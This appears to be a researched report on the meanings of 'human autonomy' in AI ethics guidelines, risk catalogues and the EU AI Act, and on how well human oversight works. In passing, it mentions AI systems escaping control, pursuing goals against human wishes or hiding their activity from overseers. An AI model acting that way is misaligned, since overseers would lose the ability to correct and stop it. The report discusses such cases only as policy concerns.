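# What "human autonomy" means in writing on AI risk: human control, self-governance and control over personal data

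## What autonomy is, and whose autonomy is meant

Autonomy means self-government. In moral philosophy, it is a person's capacity to run her own life by her own reasons and values. Many of people's duties to one another rest on it. Doctors, for example, need a patient's consent because the body and the life at stake are hers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now routinely asked to respect "human autonomy" too, in guidelines, laws and risk catalogues, but the term does not always mean the same thing there. It can refer to people's control over machines, to how they form their own choices, or to who holds data on them. Developers need to know which meaning is intended, because adding a stop button to a system does not protect its users' privacy.

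### From cities to persons

The Greek adjective *autonomos* combines *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and Greek writers used it mainly to describe cities. Andrews Reath explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) that a city was autonomous when it could pass its own laws and run its affairs without answering to a foreign power. Maria Gerolemou's *Thinking of Autonomy as Automatism* (2017) reviews the scholarship on Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Much of that scholarship separates *autonomia* from *eleutheria* (freedom). *Autonomia* was typically a weaker city's claim in its dealings with a stronger one. On one historian's account, the Athenians considered a city autonomous if it supplied ships to Athens, kept its walls and paid no tribute. An autonomous city could thus have obligations to a powerful ally and still live under its own laws.

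The word "autonomy" passed from cities to persons mostly in modern times, but its first recorded use is an exception. David McNeill (2011), in *Antigone's Autonomy*, notes that *autonomos* is first recorded in Sophocles' tragedy *Antigone*, where the chorus applies it to the heroine, who defies the king to bury her brother. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* does not mention her and names a much later exception, the orator Dio of Prusa, who lived around the year 100. Plato and Aristotle would surely have agreed that a person ruled by reason governs herself, but they did not call her autonomous. In the Renaissance the word came back into use for states and for churches that claimed independence from the Pope.

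A change in political thought prepared the transfer of the term from political communities to individuals. Social contract theorists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries held that individuals are naturally free and have authority over their own conduct, so nobody can come under another's rule except by consent. Rousseau then described freedom as obedience to a law one prescribes to oneself, and Kant built a theory of morality on that idea. The older political sense survives in talk of autonomous regions and a people's self-determination.

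Autonomy is harder to identify in a person than in a city. A city makes law by a visible procedure, such as a vote in the assembly, and anyone can check whether a foreign garrison interfered with it. A person has no such procedure, so saying that she lives by her own law requires an account of what makes a value or motive *hers*. Most of the philosophical dispute about autonomy is about what that account should be.

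### A working definition

In this report, human autonomy means a person's effective capacity to decide and act on beliefs, values and reasons that are her own. This wording is close to that of the philosopher Carina Prunkl, who identifies two requirements for autonomy in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*. The first is authenticity, which means that the person's beliefs and values are her own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. The second is agency, which means that she can act on them, and this requires certain freedoms and meaningful options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) also includes competence conditions, which cover capacities such as rational thought and self-control.

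A person can do what she wants without acting autonomously. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter from a book on the ethics of algorithmic systems, illustrates this with a set of workplace cases. In one, an employer falsely tells an employee that the company will fail unless she works extra hours without pay. She works them because she wants the company to survive. Her desire is genuine, but the employer engineered her choice by lying to her.

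In a harder case, an employer values an employee's skill so much that he keeps promoting equally qualified colleagues over her to keep her in her current role. In time she decides that the management jobs were never attractive. Nobody has lied to her or forced her, but she has adjusted her preferences to the options she had, which philosophers call adaptive preference. The chapter treats this too as a conflict with her autonomy, though a reader might reply that most people adjust their wishes to their circumstances and that this is sometimes sensible. The definition does not resolve the disagreement because it does not specify how a value becomes a person's own.

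In the working definition, an "effective" capacity is one that a person can use. The philosopher Joel Feinberg separated four things that people call autonomy: the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, and a right. A hostage keeps the capacity in Feinberg's sense, since she could govern herself again if her captors released her, and she also keeps the right. But she can't use that capacity while she is held, so the kidnapping reduces her autonomy under the working definition.

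The difference between a minimum and an ideal matters even more for warnings about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines basic autonomy as the status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, because it protects them from others who would run their lives for their own good. Ideal autonomy is a goal that perhaps nobody reaches. A warning that AI threatens autonomy may mean that people will move further from the ideal or, far more seriously, that they will fall below the minimum.

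### Why a machine's autonomy is a different thing

Engineers also use "autonomy" for a system's ability to operate without direct human intervention. Rainer Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, traces how this usage arose. On an assembly line, engineers specified both the goal and every movement towards it. "Autonomous" then described systems with more flexibility in how they reached a goal, though the goal still came from outside. A delivery robot that finds its own way around a parked van is autonomous in this sense, even though people gave it the task of delivering parcels.

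In *Autonomy*, Michael Wheeler distinguishes a mild kind of machine autonomy from a demanding kind. A machine has the mild kind when people cede significant control to it in some domain. To have the demanding kind, it would have to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. Wheeler takes the possibility of such a machine seriously, and Prunkl does not rule it out. But the mild sense is the relevant one when a manufacturer advertises an autonomous vehicle or a ministry debates autonomous weapons.

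The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) goes further and calls it "somewhat of a misnomer" to apply the word "autonomy" to artefacts at all. The group, which advises the European Commission, reserves autonomy for beings that can set their own standards and choose their own purposes, and it puts "autonomous" in inverted commas even in the title. Fiorella Battaglia's *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly treats personal autonomy as a condition of moral agency, and machine autonomy as a description of what a system can do in operation.

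Some authors write as if human autonomy and machine autonomy were one thing, available in a fixed amount, so that every task a machine performs alone leaves people with less. Prunkl cites a 1997 paper on automated vehicles that describes a "transfer" of human autonomy to the system. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, refers to an "area of conflict" between the autonomy of the application and that of its users.

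Prunkl answers with an example that doesn't involve a machine. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and tells him, "Choose what you want". John makes decisions that Sarah would otherwise have made, but it would be odd to say that she has given up her autonomy, because she chose to delegate and knew what she was delegating. Prunkl argues that the same is true of delegating to software.

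One can object that people often delegate because they have to. Sarah, for example, may have had no time and nobody else to ask. Prunkl replies that people already depend on electricity, on fire and above all on one another, and that hardly anyone would have autonomy if it meant independence. Prunkl's criterion is whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. This seems right, but it leaves the difficulty of deciding which kinds of dependence are legitimate, and Prunkl offers no test for that.

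Prunkl denies only that human autonomy must fall as machine autonomy rises. Automated loan decisions can still close off important options for applicants, and recommendation algorithms can keep users on a platform for longer than they would approve of if they thought about it. In both cases the damage comes from what the system does to people and how a company uses it. A platform whose clerks picked every post by hand, with the same aim and success, would wrong its users just as much.

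The comparison with Sarah is also limited because she delegates only her own shopping. When a bank lets software decide on loans, the decision affects someone else, the applicant. The bank's free and informed choice to use the software cannot show that the applicant's autonomy is intact. Judging whether delegation is harmful therefore requires asking who delegated the decision and whose life it affects.

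### Freedom, single decisions and whole lives

Philosophers usually distinguish autonomy from freedom, though the two words are near synonyms in everyday speech. Freedom concerns whether anything stops a person from acting and, on some accounts, whether she has the means to get what she wants. Autonomy concerns the desires and values that move her to act. Someone who scrolls through a feed until two in the morning, on an impulse she would disown if she thought about it, is free to close the app, but her autonomy is doubtful.

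Philosophers disagree about whether the reverse can happen. Some would call a political prisoner autonomous if she knows her own mind and holds to her convictions, because they think competence and authenticity are enough. Others think autonomy also requires suitable surroundings, including real options, and would say that prison has taken it from her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a compromise on which she has autonomy, but in a less robust form. The working definition leans towards the view that requires options, since a capacity that someone cannot use is not effective. This makes sense for AI because a system that refuses someone a loan does not change her ability to reason, so a definition limited to what goes on in her mind would not count the refusal as a loss of autonomy.

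Autonomy can also concern one decision or a whole life, and a person may have either without the other. The standard example is an addicted smoker who governs her life well in general but cannot control this one habit. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* gives an example in each direction. Ali controls most of her life, but her employer keeps giving her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others, so she lacks autonomy over her work while keeping it overall. Bari is poor and lives in an isolated community, where her family expects her to cook, to care for her relatives and to obey her husband. She has wide latitude in how she does these things, so she has autonomy over many small decisions but not over her life as a whole.

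Ali's case shows that an interference can be wrong even when it doesn't affect the rest of a person's life. Bari's case is more troubling for anyone who wants to check how AI systems affect autonomy, because an auditor could examine each of Bari's choices, find no deceit or threat, and miss what is wrong.

Writers on AI risk often move between autonomy over single decisions and autonomy over a whole life without saying so. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life and compares its loss to slavery. The comparison makes sense for a whole life, but hardly for a driver who lets a navigation app choose the route. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, a single entry covers both people who delegate key decisions to AI and people who lose the ability to shape a fulfilling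 life. Delegation may lead to that loss if people hand over enough decisions or lose the skill to take them back, but this claim needs its own evidence.

### Three readings and a loan application

"Human autonomy" has three main senses in writing on AI. The first is human control, in which autonomy is safe when people can decide what AI systems do, including whether to delegate a decision to a system and whether to take it back. The second is rational self-governance, the capacity to reflect on one's motives and act on those one endorses. The third is informational self-determination, a person's authority to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of data about her. Germany's Constitutional Court recognised this idea in its 1983 judgment on the census. All three senses draw on the broader notion of individual self-determination, which is a person's effective authority over important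 matters of her own life.

This example helps to distinguish these meanings of autonomy. A woman applies to her bank for a loan to open a workshop. Software calculates a score from personal data: her income, her repayment record and information the bank obtained from other companies. The score is low. A bank employee sees it and can choose whether to override it.

Someone who understands autonomy as human control will first ask whether the employee can recognise and disregard a bad score, and whether the bank could stop using the software if it wanted to. It is less clear whether the applicant is one of the "people" who should have control, or whether it is enough that some human being has it.

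If autonomy is rational self-governance, the applicant's autonomy depends on whether she decided to borrow for reasons she endorses, with adequate information and without manipulation, and whether she learns enough about the refusal to reconsider her plans sensibly. One could also ask whether the employee is weighing her application or merely following the number on the screen.

Informational self-determination concerns whether she had any say over what the other companies passed on about her, and over the bank's use of that information to judge her. In that respect, the problem may have begun before she applied.

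Individual self-determination concerns how much authority she still has over whether she opens the workshop, and over the working life she meant to build around it.

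## How guidelines and risk catalogues use the word

Companies, ministries and international bodies began to publish ethical principles for AI in large numbers around 2017, and two teams of researchers soon collected them to see what they had in common. Their counts are several years old and describe an early stage of AI policy, but they show how many different concerns the word "autonomy" already covered.

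### What the early reviews counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. They grouped the recurring ideas in these documents under eleven principles. Freedom and autonomy ranked seventh, appearing in 34 documents, compared with 73 for transparency and 47 for privacy.

The 34 documents did not necessarily use the word "autonomy", because Jobin and colleagues also put consent, choice, self-determination, liberty and empowerment under this heading. They cite only six documents for autonomy in general and two for informational self-determination. Other documents concern the freedom to flourish, to withdraw consent or to determine one's affairs by democratic means. A few concern freedom from things such as manipulation, surveillance and technological experiments.

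The idea that people should control data about themselves was more common than its technical name. Jobin and colleagues cite five documents according to which organisations promote freedom and autonomy by not collecting or spreading data without informed consent. They also point out that giving individuals more control over their data is hard to reconcile with another popular demand, removing bias from a system, which often requires larger and more varied datasets.

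The eleven principles include autonomy but not human control, whereas *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) has a heading for human control and none for autonomy. Fjeld and colleagues chose 36 prominent documents, coded the principles in each by hand and sorted them into eight themes. "Human control of technology" appeared in 69% of the documents and privacy in 97%. A document counted towards human control if it called for human review of automated decisions, a way to opt out of such decisions, or human control in a more general sense. As *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) notes, the team also found that autonomy is typically the theoretical basis for these principles.

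The two reviews therefore give different answers about which meaning of autonomy is most common. This is partly because their samples differ. Privacy appears in 56% of the documents in the larger collection and in nearly all of the prominent documents in the smaller one. The results also depend on the headings, which the researchers had to choose before counting. Neither team set out to count meanings of "autonomy", and their figures don't show how often authors intended each one.

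### Four texts compared

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles. The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on the ethics of AI for health in 2021. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a binding convention on AI. Article 7 requires its parties to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy", and an explanatory report comments on what this means.

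| Text | Human control | Rational self-governance | Informational self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | Human oversight of work processes in AI systems | No unjustified coercion, deception or manipulation | Privacy belongs to a different principle, prevention of harm |
| OECD (2019) | "Capacity for human determination" as a safeguard | Autonomy appears in a list of values, without explanation | Privacy and data protection are a separate item in that list |
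| WHO (2021) | People stay in control of health-care systems and medical decisions | Patients understand the part AI plays in their care and give valid consent | Privacy, confidentiality and data protection are part of autonomy |
| Council of Europe (2024) | Individuals control the use and impact of AI in their own lives | People make choices without coercion | Privacy has its own provision, Article 11 |

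All four texts include some form of human control, but they differ over who should have it. The WHO's experts wanted "humans" to remain in control of medical decisions, and a hospital can meet that demand by leaving the decision to a doctor. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives control to the individuals whose lives the technology affects. If a bank employee can override the loan applicant's score, a human controls the decision, but the applicant has gained no control over the use of AI in her own life.

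The OECD's original wording, "capacity for human determination", does not specify whose determination counts. When member countries revised the principles in 2024, they replaced the phrase with a reference to human agency and oversight. The new wording is easier to apply because an organisation can set up oversight. It also moves the safeguard closer to human control over machines.

The EU expert group's paragraph on respect for human autonomy covers the most ideas in the fewest words. It begins with people's self-determination and their part in the democratic process. It then rules out AI systems that "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans", a concern about how people come to their decisions. Next it calls for systems that strengthen human skills and for human oversight of work processes, and it ends with support for people at work and the creation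 of meaningful work. A developer could satisfy the demand for oversight and violate the others. For example, if an online shop's staff closely supervise a manipulative recommendation system, the system has human oversight but still manipulates customers.

The same paragraph applies to people "interacting with AI systems". Read literally, this excludes a loan applicant who never uses the bank's software. The group addressed this gap outside the principle, in a more detailed requirement later in the guidelines that refers to the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

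The WHO's guidance puts all three readings of autonomy under a single principle. Combining them is less odd in medicine than elsewhere, because doctors have long treated both consent and confidentiality as duties to the patient. But the principle begins with the concern that decision-making power could pass from people to machines, which is close to the idea of a "transfer" of autonomy that Prunkl rejects. The WHO's requirement of valid consent fits Prunkl's view better, since a patient can knowingly agree to let software read her scan.

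In its 2018 statement, the European Group on Ethics supplied one line of reasoning by which control over machines came to stand for autonomy. The group started from people's freedom to set their own standards and live by them. It inferred that people must take responsibility for AI systems, which requires "control over and knowledge about" those systems. Control, in this argument, is a means for people to live by their own standards. Later authors often kept the emphasis on control but left out that purpose. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, for example, whose 2019 framework Prunkl also quotes, described what autonomy protects as "human decision-making power". The EU's AI Act went further, since its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems but is not presented as a definition of autonomy.

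### Where risk catalogues put autonomy

Ethical guidelines can cover several ideas of autonomy in the same paragraph. People who compile risk catalogues have to decide which entry each risk belongs to, so their choices show more about what they mean by "autonomy".

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. Its entry 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers decisions by AI systems that "diminish human control and autonomy", as well as people's delegation of key decisions to AI. Possible results include a feeling of disempowerment and a loss of mental capacities. The repository does not explain how control and autonomy differ. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT web page about an expert survey, keeps "autonomy" in the entry's title but shortens the phrase in the definition to "diminish human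 control".

Other entries in the repository also concern autonomy. According to the repository, false information (entry 3.1) and excessive reliance on AI (entry 5.1) can undermine it. The repository puts deliberate manipulation of a person's beliefs or behaviour under fraud and scams, in a group of risks from malicious actors. It puts AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes under misalignment, in yet another group, and it groups privacy with security. Someone who looked up only entry 5.2 would miss much of what rational self-governance involves and all of informational self-determination.

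The compilers had a good reason for this. They wanted categories that do not overlap, so they sorted risks largely by how the harm comes about. People can lose autonomy in many ways, so it does not fit easily into such a scheme. A bank could deprive an applicant of autonomy by secretly buying data, giving a misleading explanation or issuing an automated refusal that nobody checks, and each of these would fall under a different category in the repository.

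The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separates control from autonomy more clearly. Its chapter on malfunctions covers loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Risks to human autonomy appear in the chapter on systemic risks, next to effects on the labour market. The concern there is that habitual reliance on AI may weaken people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Prunkl helped write the report, which may be why it keeps the two ideas apart.

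The separation is useful because a society could keep perfect control over its AI systems while its members forgot how to judge anything without them, and an AI system could escape a laboratory's control before it had affected anyone's ability to reason. The report also has a section on influence and manipulation, but it is in the chapter on malicious use, so the discussion of autonomy is again split between different places. The 2025 edition had a separate section on privacy under systemic risks, but the 2026 edition, which has a narrower scope, does not.

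### What experts rated and what companies acknowledge

The repository's categories matter in practice because researchers use them to collect opinions and data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise, and 127 claimed expertise in the loss of human agency and autonomy.

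The experts did not place this risk among the five most severe, whose average scores ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It was also not among the five they most often chose as a top concern. They still gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. These figures are averages of expert belief, and the researchers warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

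The experts' comments raise doubts about what the average rating for this entry measured, because they describe quite different harms. One expert imagined that people would leave their decisions to the tools of two companies and lose the ability to think critically. Another feared that society would depend so heavily on a system of millions of AI agents that nobody could turn it off. A third wrote about emotional dependence on chatbots and suicide among young people, and a fourth about sticky default settings and financial losses above $10,000. The second comment is about human control, and the others are mostly about people's minds, habits and relationships.

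The severity scale made the problem worse because it had no column for autonomy. The researchers defined harm in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. The privacy column ran from a contained breach of basic data to a "total surveillance state". An expert who thought AI would leave people less able to run their own lives, without killing or impoverishing them, had to record this as a violation of rights or as damage to democracy. This may have lowered the ratings for loss of autonomy, though the study provides no way to test that.

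In a related study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined which AI risks companies acknowledge in public. They used 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and from 100 others drawn at random from the next 900. Software found passages about AI and sorted them by risk, and human reviewers then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 4% acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk and 26% acknowledged loss of privacy. For the 1,000 largest, the researchers estimated 0.4% and 11.6%.

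The 0.4% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that extends up to 3.1%, but the contrast with privacy is still large. The estimate is based on four companies in the top 100 that mentioned the risk, all in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and media. None of the 100 smaller companies in the sample mentioned it. The Delphi panel had given companies that deploy AI an average responsibility rating of 4.2 out of 5 for addressing this risk, yet only 4% of the deployers in the top 100 acknowledged it.

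Saeri and colleagues counted statements that a risk exists and treated human oversight as a remedy, so their counts do not show that large companies ignore human control. They quote the chip maker Intel, which calls human oversight "key to minimising the risk of Generative AI", but they classed the passage under discrimination and fraud because those were the dangers Intel described. Many companies may likewise promise human oversight to catch errors and bias, without thinking of it as protecting anyone's autonomy. By contrast, companies have had more practice naming privacy as a risk, because it has been the subject of laws and fines for decades.

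The sample contains only listed companies, so it leaves out some leading AI developers, including OpenAI. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the models are meant to serve people within limits OpenAI sets and under human oversight. Human agency is therefore a separate value from obedience and oversight. This makes sense, because a model that followed a student's every instruction, including to write all her essays, could leave her less able to form her own views.

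### A patchwork and its costs

Prunkl describes the recommendations in the policy literature as "seemingly disjoint". For example, a government needs rules on fraud and targeting to protect voters from a firm like Cambridge Analytica, which used personal data to try to influence elections. It needs technical standards for vehicles to give the passenger of a driverless car authority over most of the car's functions. Both would count as measures to protect human autonomy, but progress on one brings no progress on the other. Some documents, such as the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, mention autonomy without defining it.

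Prunkl accepts that some variety is inevitable, since philosophers have disagreed about autonomy for centuries, but objects that guideline writers rarely acknowledge the variety or explain what their recommendations have in common. This makes it harder for developers to put the principle into practice. It also prevents a systematic study of when AI helps or harms people's autonomy, because researchers would first have to agree on what to look for. And it lets researchers and policymakers misunderstand one another because they use the same word for different things. Prunkl proposes sorting the concerns by whether they affect authenticity or agency.

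The ambiguity of "autonomy" probably matters less in detailed guidelines, because developers rarely work from a single word. The EU expert group, for instance, followed its four principles with seven more specific requirements, and an engineer who has to provide a stop button doesn't need to know which theory of autonomy justifies it. The ambiguity matters more where someone has to condense autonomy into a single entry, score or box on a form. Prunkl relies on the wording of the documents and cites no case in which the confusion misled a regulator or developer. The comments in the Delphi study come close to such a case, since experts scored the same risk with different dangers in mind.

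The complaint about missing structure is also harder to answer than the complaint about variety. Developers can choose one of several measures of fairness and test a system against it, even if they disagree about which is right. Autonomy has no comparable set of measures, and a developer who is unsure what the word means can't begin to create them.

### Does frequent use make a meaning correct?

There is some reason to treat the most frequent use of "human autonomy" as its accepted meaning. Words mean what their users mean by them, and lexicographers find out what that is by collecting examples. Courts also start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. If nearly everyone in AI policy used "human autonomy" for control over machines, a lawyer who insisted on Kant's meaning would be misreading the documents.

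However, the available counts do not show that kind of agreement. The reviews by Jobin and Fjeld measured how often broad themes appear, and their results depend on the headings the reviewers chose. The documents they counted are also not all independent of one another. The European Group on Ethics' statement and the EU expert group's guidelines are both among the 84 in the larger review, and the expert group explicitly built on the earlier statement. A committee that adopts another's vocabulary adds one to the count without making a new judgement about what the word should mean.

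The documents also came from a narrow range of issuers. Jobin and colleagues found that the United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third of them, while no African or South American country had issued its own. Private companies issued the most, with 19 documents, followed by government agencies with 18. Companies have an interest in which meaning of autonomy prevails, though their views may also be sincere. For example, a bank can appoint an employee to review loan decisions fairly cheaply, but giving applicants a say over the data it buys about them could change its whole method of scoring.

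Agreement on usage would not settle the moral question. Even if every guideline equated autonomy with human control, readers would not know whether a bank that controls its software has treated an applicant as someone entitled to run her own life. That depends on what people are owed, and an author who thinks the common usage misses something important can argue for a different one.

Readers of AI policy have often seen "autonomy" used in connection with human oversight, so they are likely to think of control when a text doesn't explain the word. They are much less likely to think of informational self-determination, a term for which the larger review cites just two documents out of 84. An author who means that people should decide what happens to data about them would therefore be clearer saying so.

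## Autonomy as human control of AI systems

On the human control reading, people keep their autonomy if they decide whether, when and how to delegate to an AI system, and can reverse that delegation. A bank that lets software score loan applications keeps control if it chose the software knowingly and could return to human judgement next month. It loses some control if it has dismissed its loan officers, or if the remaining staff have forgotten how to judge an application, because it can no longer reverse the delegation.

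Defining autonomy as human control makes it easier to audit. An auditor can check who approves a decision and whether a stop button works, but can't easily assess a customer's motives. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* accordingly combines "autonomy and control" in one dimension and has assessors examine how developers divide tasks between people and the AI application.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

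Human oversight is the usual means of human control, and *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) names its three traditional forms. With a human in the loop, the system can't complete a decision without a person. An employee at the bank would look at every score and grant or refuse the loan herself. With a human on the loop, the software decides while a person watches and may step in. The employee might review each day's refusals and reopen any that looked odd. A human in command decides about the system as a whole, including whether to use it at all and for which decisions. At the bank, management would probably do this.

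Only the human in command decides whether to delegate. For example, a bank employee who reviews every score has a say in each loan, but she did not decide that the bank should use scores.

The word "loop" can also mislead. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace it to engineers' diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to the machine. A supervisor who joined that circuit could change what the machine did. In everyday use, keeping colleagues "in the loop" only means sharing information with them, without expecting them to act on it. A loan decision has no circuit like the one in the engineers' diagrams, because the refusal goes to the applicant and not back to the companies that supplied her data. A bank could therefore truthfully describe an employee who only receives a copy of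 each decision as "in the loop".

### What Article 14 requires

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act spells out what oversight involves. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
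- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or other evidence should prevail
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

Providers build some of these safeguards into the product and leave others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

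None of these duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as systems for credit assessment, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

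The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Some of these rights protect parts of a person's autonomy, but anyone who cites the article as a protection for autonomy has to explain how oversight would have that effect.

### An argument from oversight to autonomy

Guidelines seldom spell out this explanation. It could run as follows:

1. A person can intervene in what the AI system does.
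2. She understands enough to intervene well.
3. Her intervention takes effect.
4. Therefore, human autonomy is safe.

The premises resemble an account of effective oversight by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They consider an overseer effective if she has causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit her role. But their account is about reducing risk. They list human autonomy among other possible aims of oversight and leave it for others to discuss, though they see no obvious conflict. So even if the premises are true, the argument needs a further step to reach its conclusion.

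The premise that a person can intervene is harder to satisfy than it seems. A developer can easily add a stop button, but the overseer also has to be in a position to press it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. In other jobs, the overseer may have only a fraction of a second to override the system. A system that could hide its activity from its overseers would make intervention harder still. The premise should therefore be about what an ordinary employee can do on an ordinary shift, and a stop button is weak evidence of that.

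### Does the overseer understand enough?

It is much harder to ensure that the person overseeing a system understands enough to intervene well, partly because of automation bias. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when a system usually works, because it is then rational for people to focus on other tasks. After a long period without trouble, they may fall into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

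*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on how people check AI suggestions, with 2,784 participants recruited on a platform for paid online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to judge whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared these figures by hand so that they could control the errors.

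The researchers varied three conditions at random. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others could reject it without correcting it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could also win a bonus for accuracy. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

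Participants who had to enter a correct figure rejected fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was slightly higher in a simple comparison, at 68% against 66%, but not in a statistical model that took other factors into account. Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. People who had just seen the supposed AI get three suggestions wrong in a row were no better at catching its later mistakes.

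The stable accuracy does not show that the extra work was harmless. If a bank required a written justification for every override, its employees might likewise make fewer unnecessary changes and let more wrong scores stand. The bank's accuracy figures would look the same, but more creditworthy applicants could be refused a loan because nobody corrected a wrong score. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers behave this way, but their experiment cannot show whether they do.

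Participants caught some kinds of errors much more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A bank employee might similarly notice that the software has misread an applicant's income, but not that it has given too much weight to a change of address.

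Among the roughly 1,230 participants who had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, sceptics were more accurate because they overlooked fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. An organisation that relies on enthusiasts to volunteer as supervisors of its new software may therefore end up with less accurate supervisors.

The study had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether participants misapplied the rules because they deferred to the AI or because the task was difficult. This matters less for the argument about oversight than for the psychology of automation bias, since an overseer who misses an error is of little help whether she misunderstood the rules or trusted the AI too much.

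The participants were also not experts, and professionals may do better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine asked paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Thirteen studies are too few to settle whether professionals do better, but they are a reason not to assume that the results for online workers would hold for experienced loan officers.

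Expertise does not remove the whole problem, however. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. This is a strict comparison, since a team can fall short of the better partner and still beat the weaker one. But the result is a problem for anyone who relies on oversight, because human supervisors may add less as AI systems improve, or even overrule the systems when they are right.

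### Does her intervention take effect?

An override gives a person no control if it has no effect. Sterz and colleagues call it a "pseudo-option" when a person only seems to have influence, for example because the stop button is broken or her organisation ignores her decisions by default. The bank might let its employee flag a score as doubtful but still send out the refusal.

Pseudo-options may also affect how people see their own role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reports, and the participants were right that they had little influence. Still, an employee who learns that her objections change nothing has little reason to study the next case closely.

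A well-informed employee with real power may still use that power badly, and the three premises do not rule this out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who supervises a university's admissions software and overrules it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. More ordinary conflicts of interest can have similar effects. If the bank blames its employee for every default on a loan she approved against the software's advice, but never for turning away a good customer, she will have a strong incentive to accept low scores. Sterz and colleagues therefore add fitting intentions to their conditions, and the argument from oversight needs the same addition.

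### When oversight is only nominal

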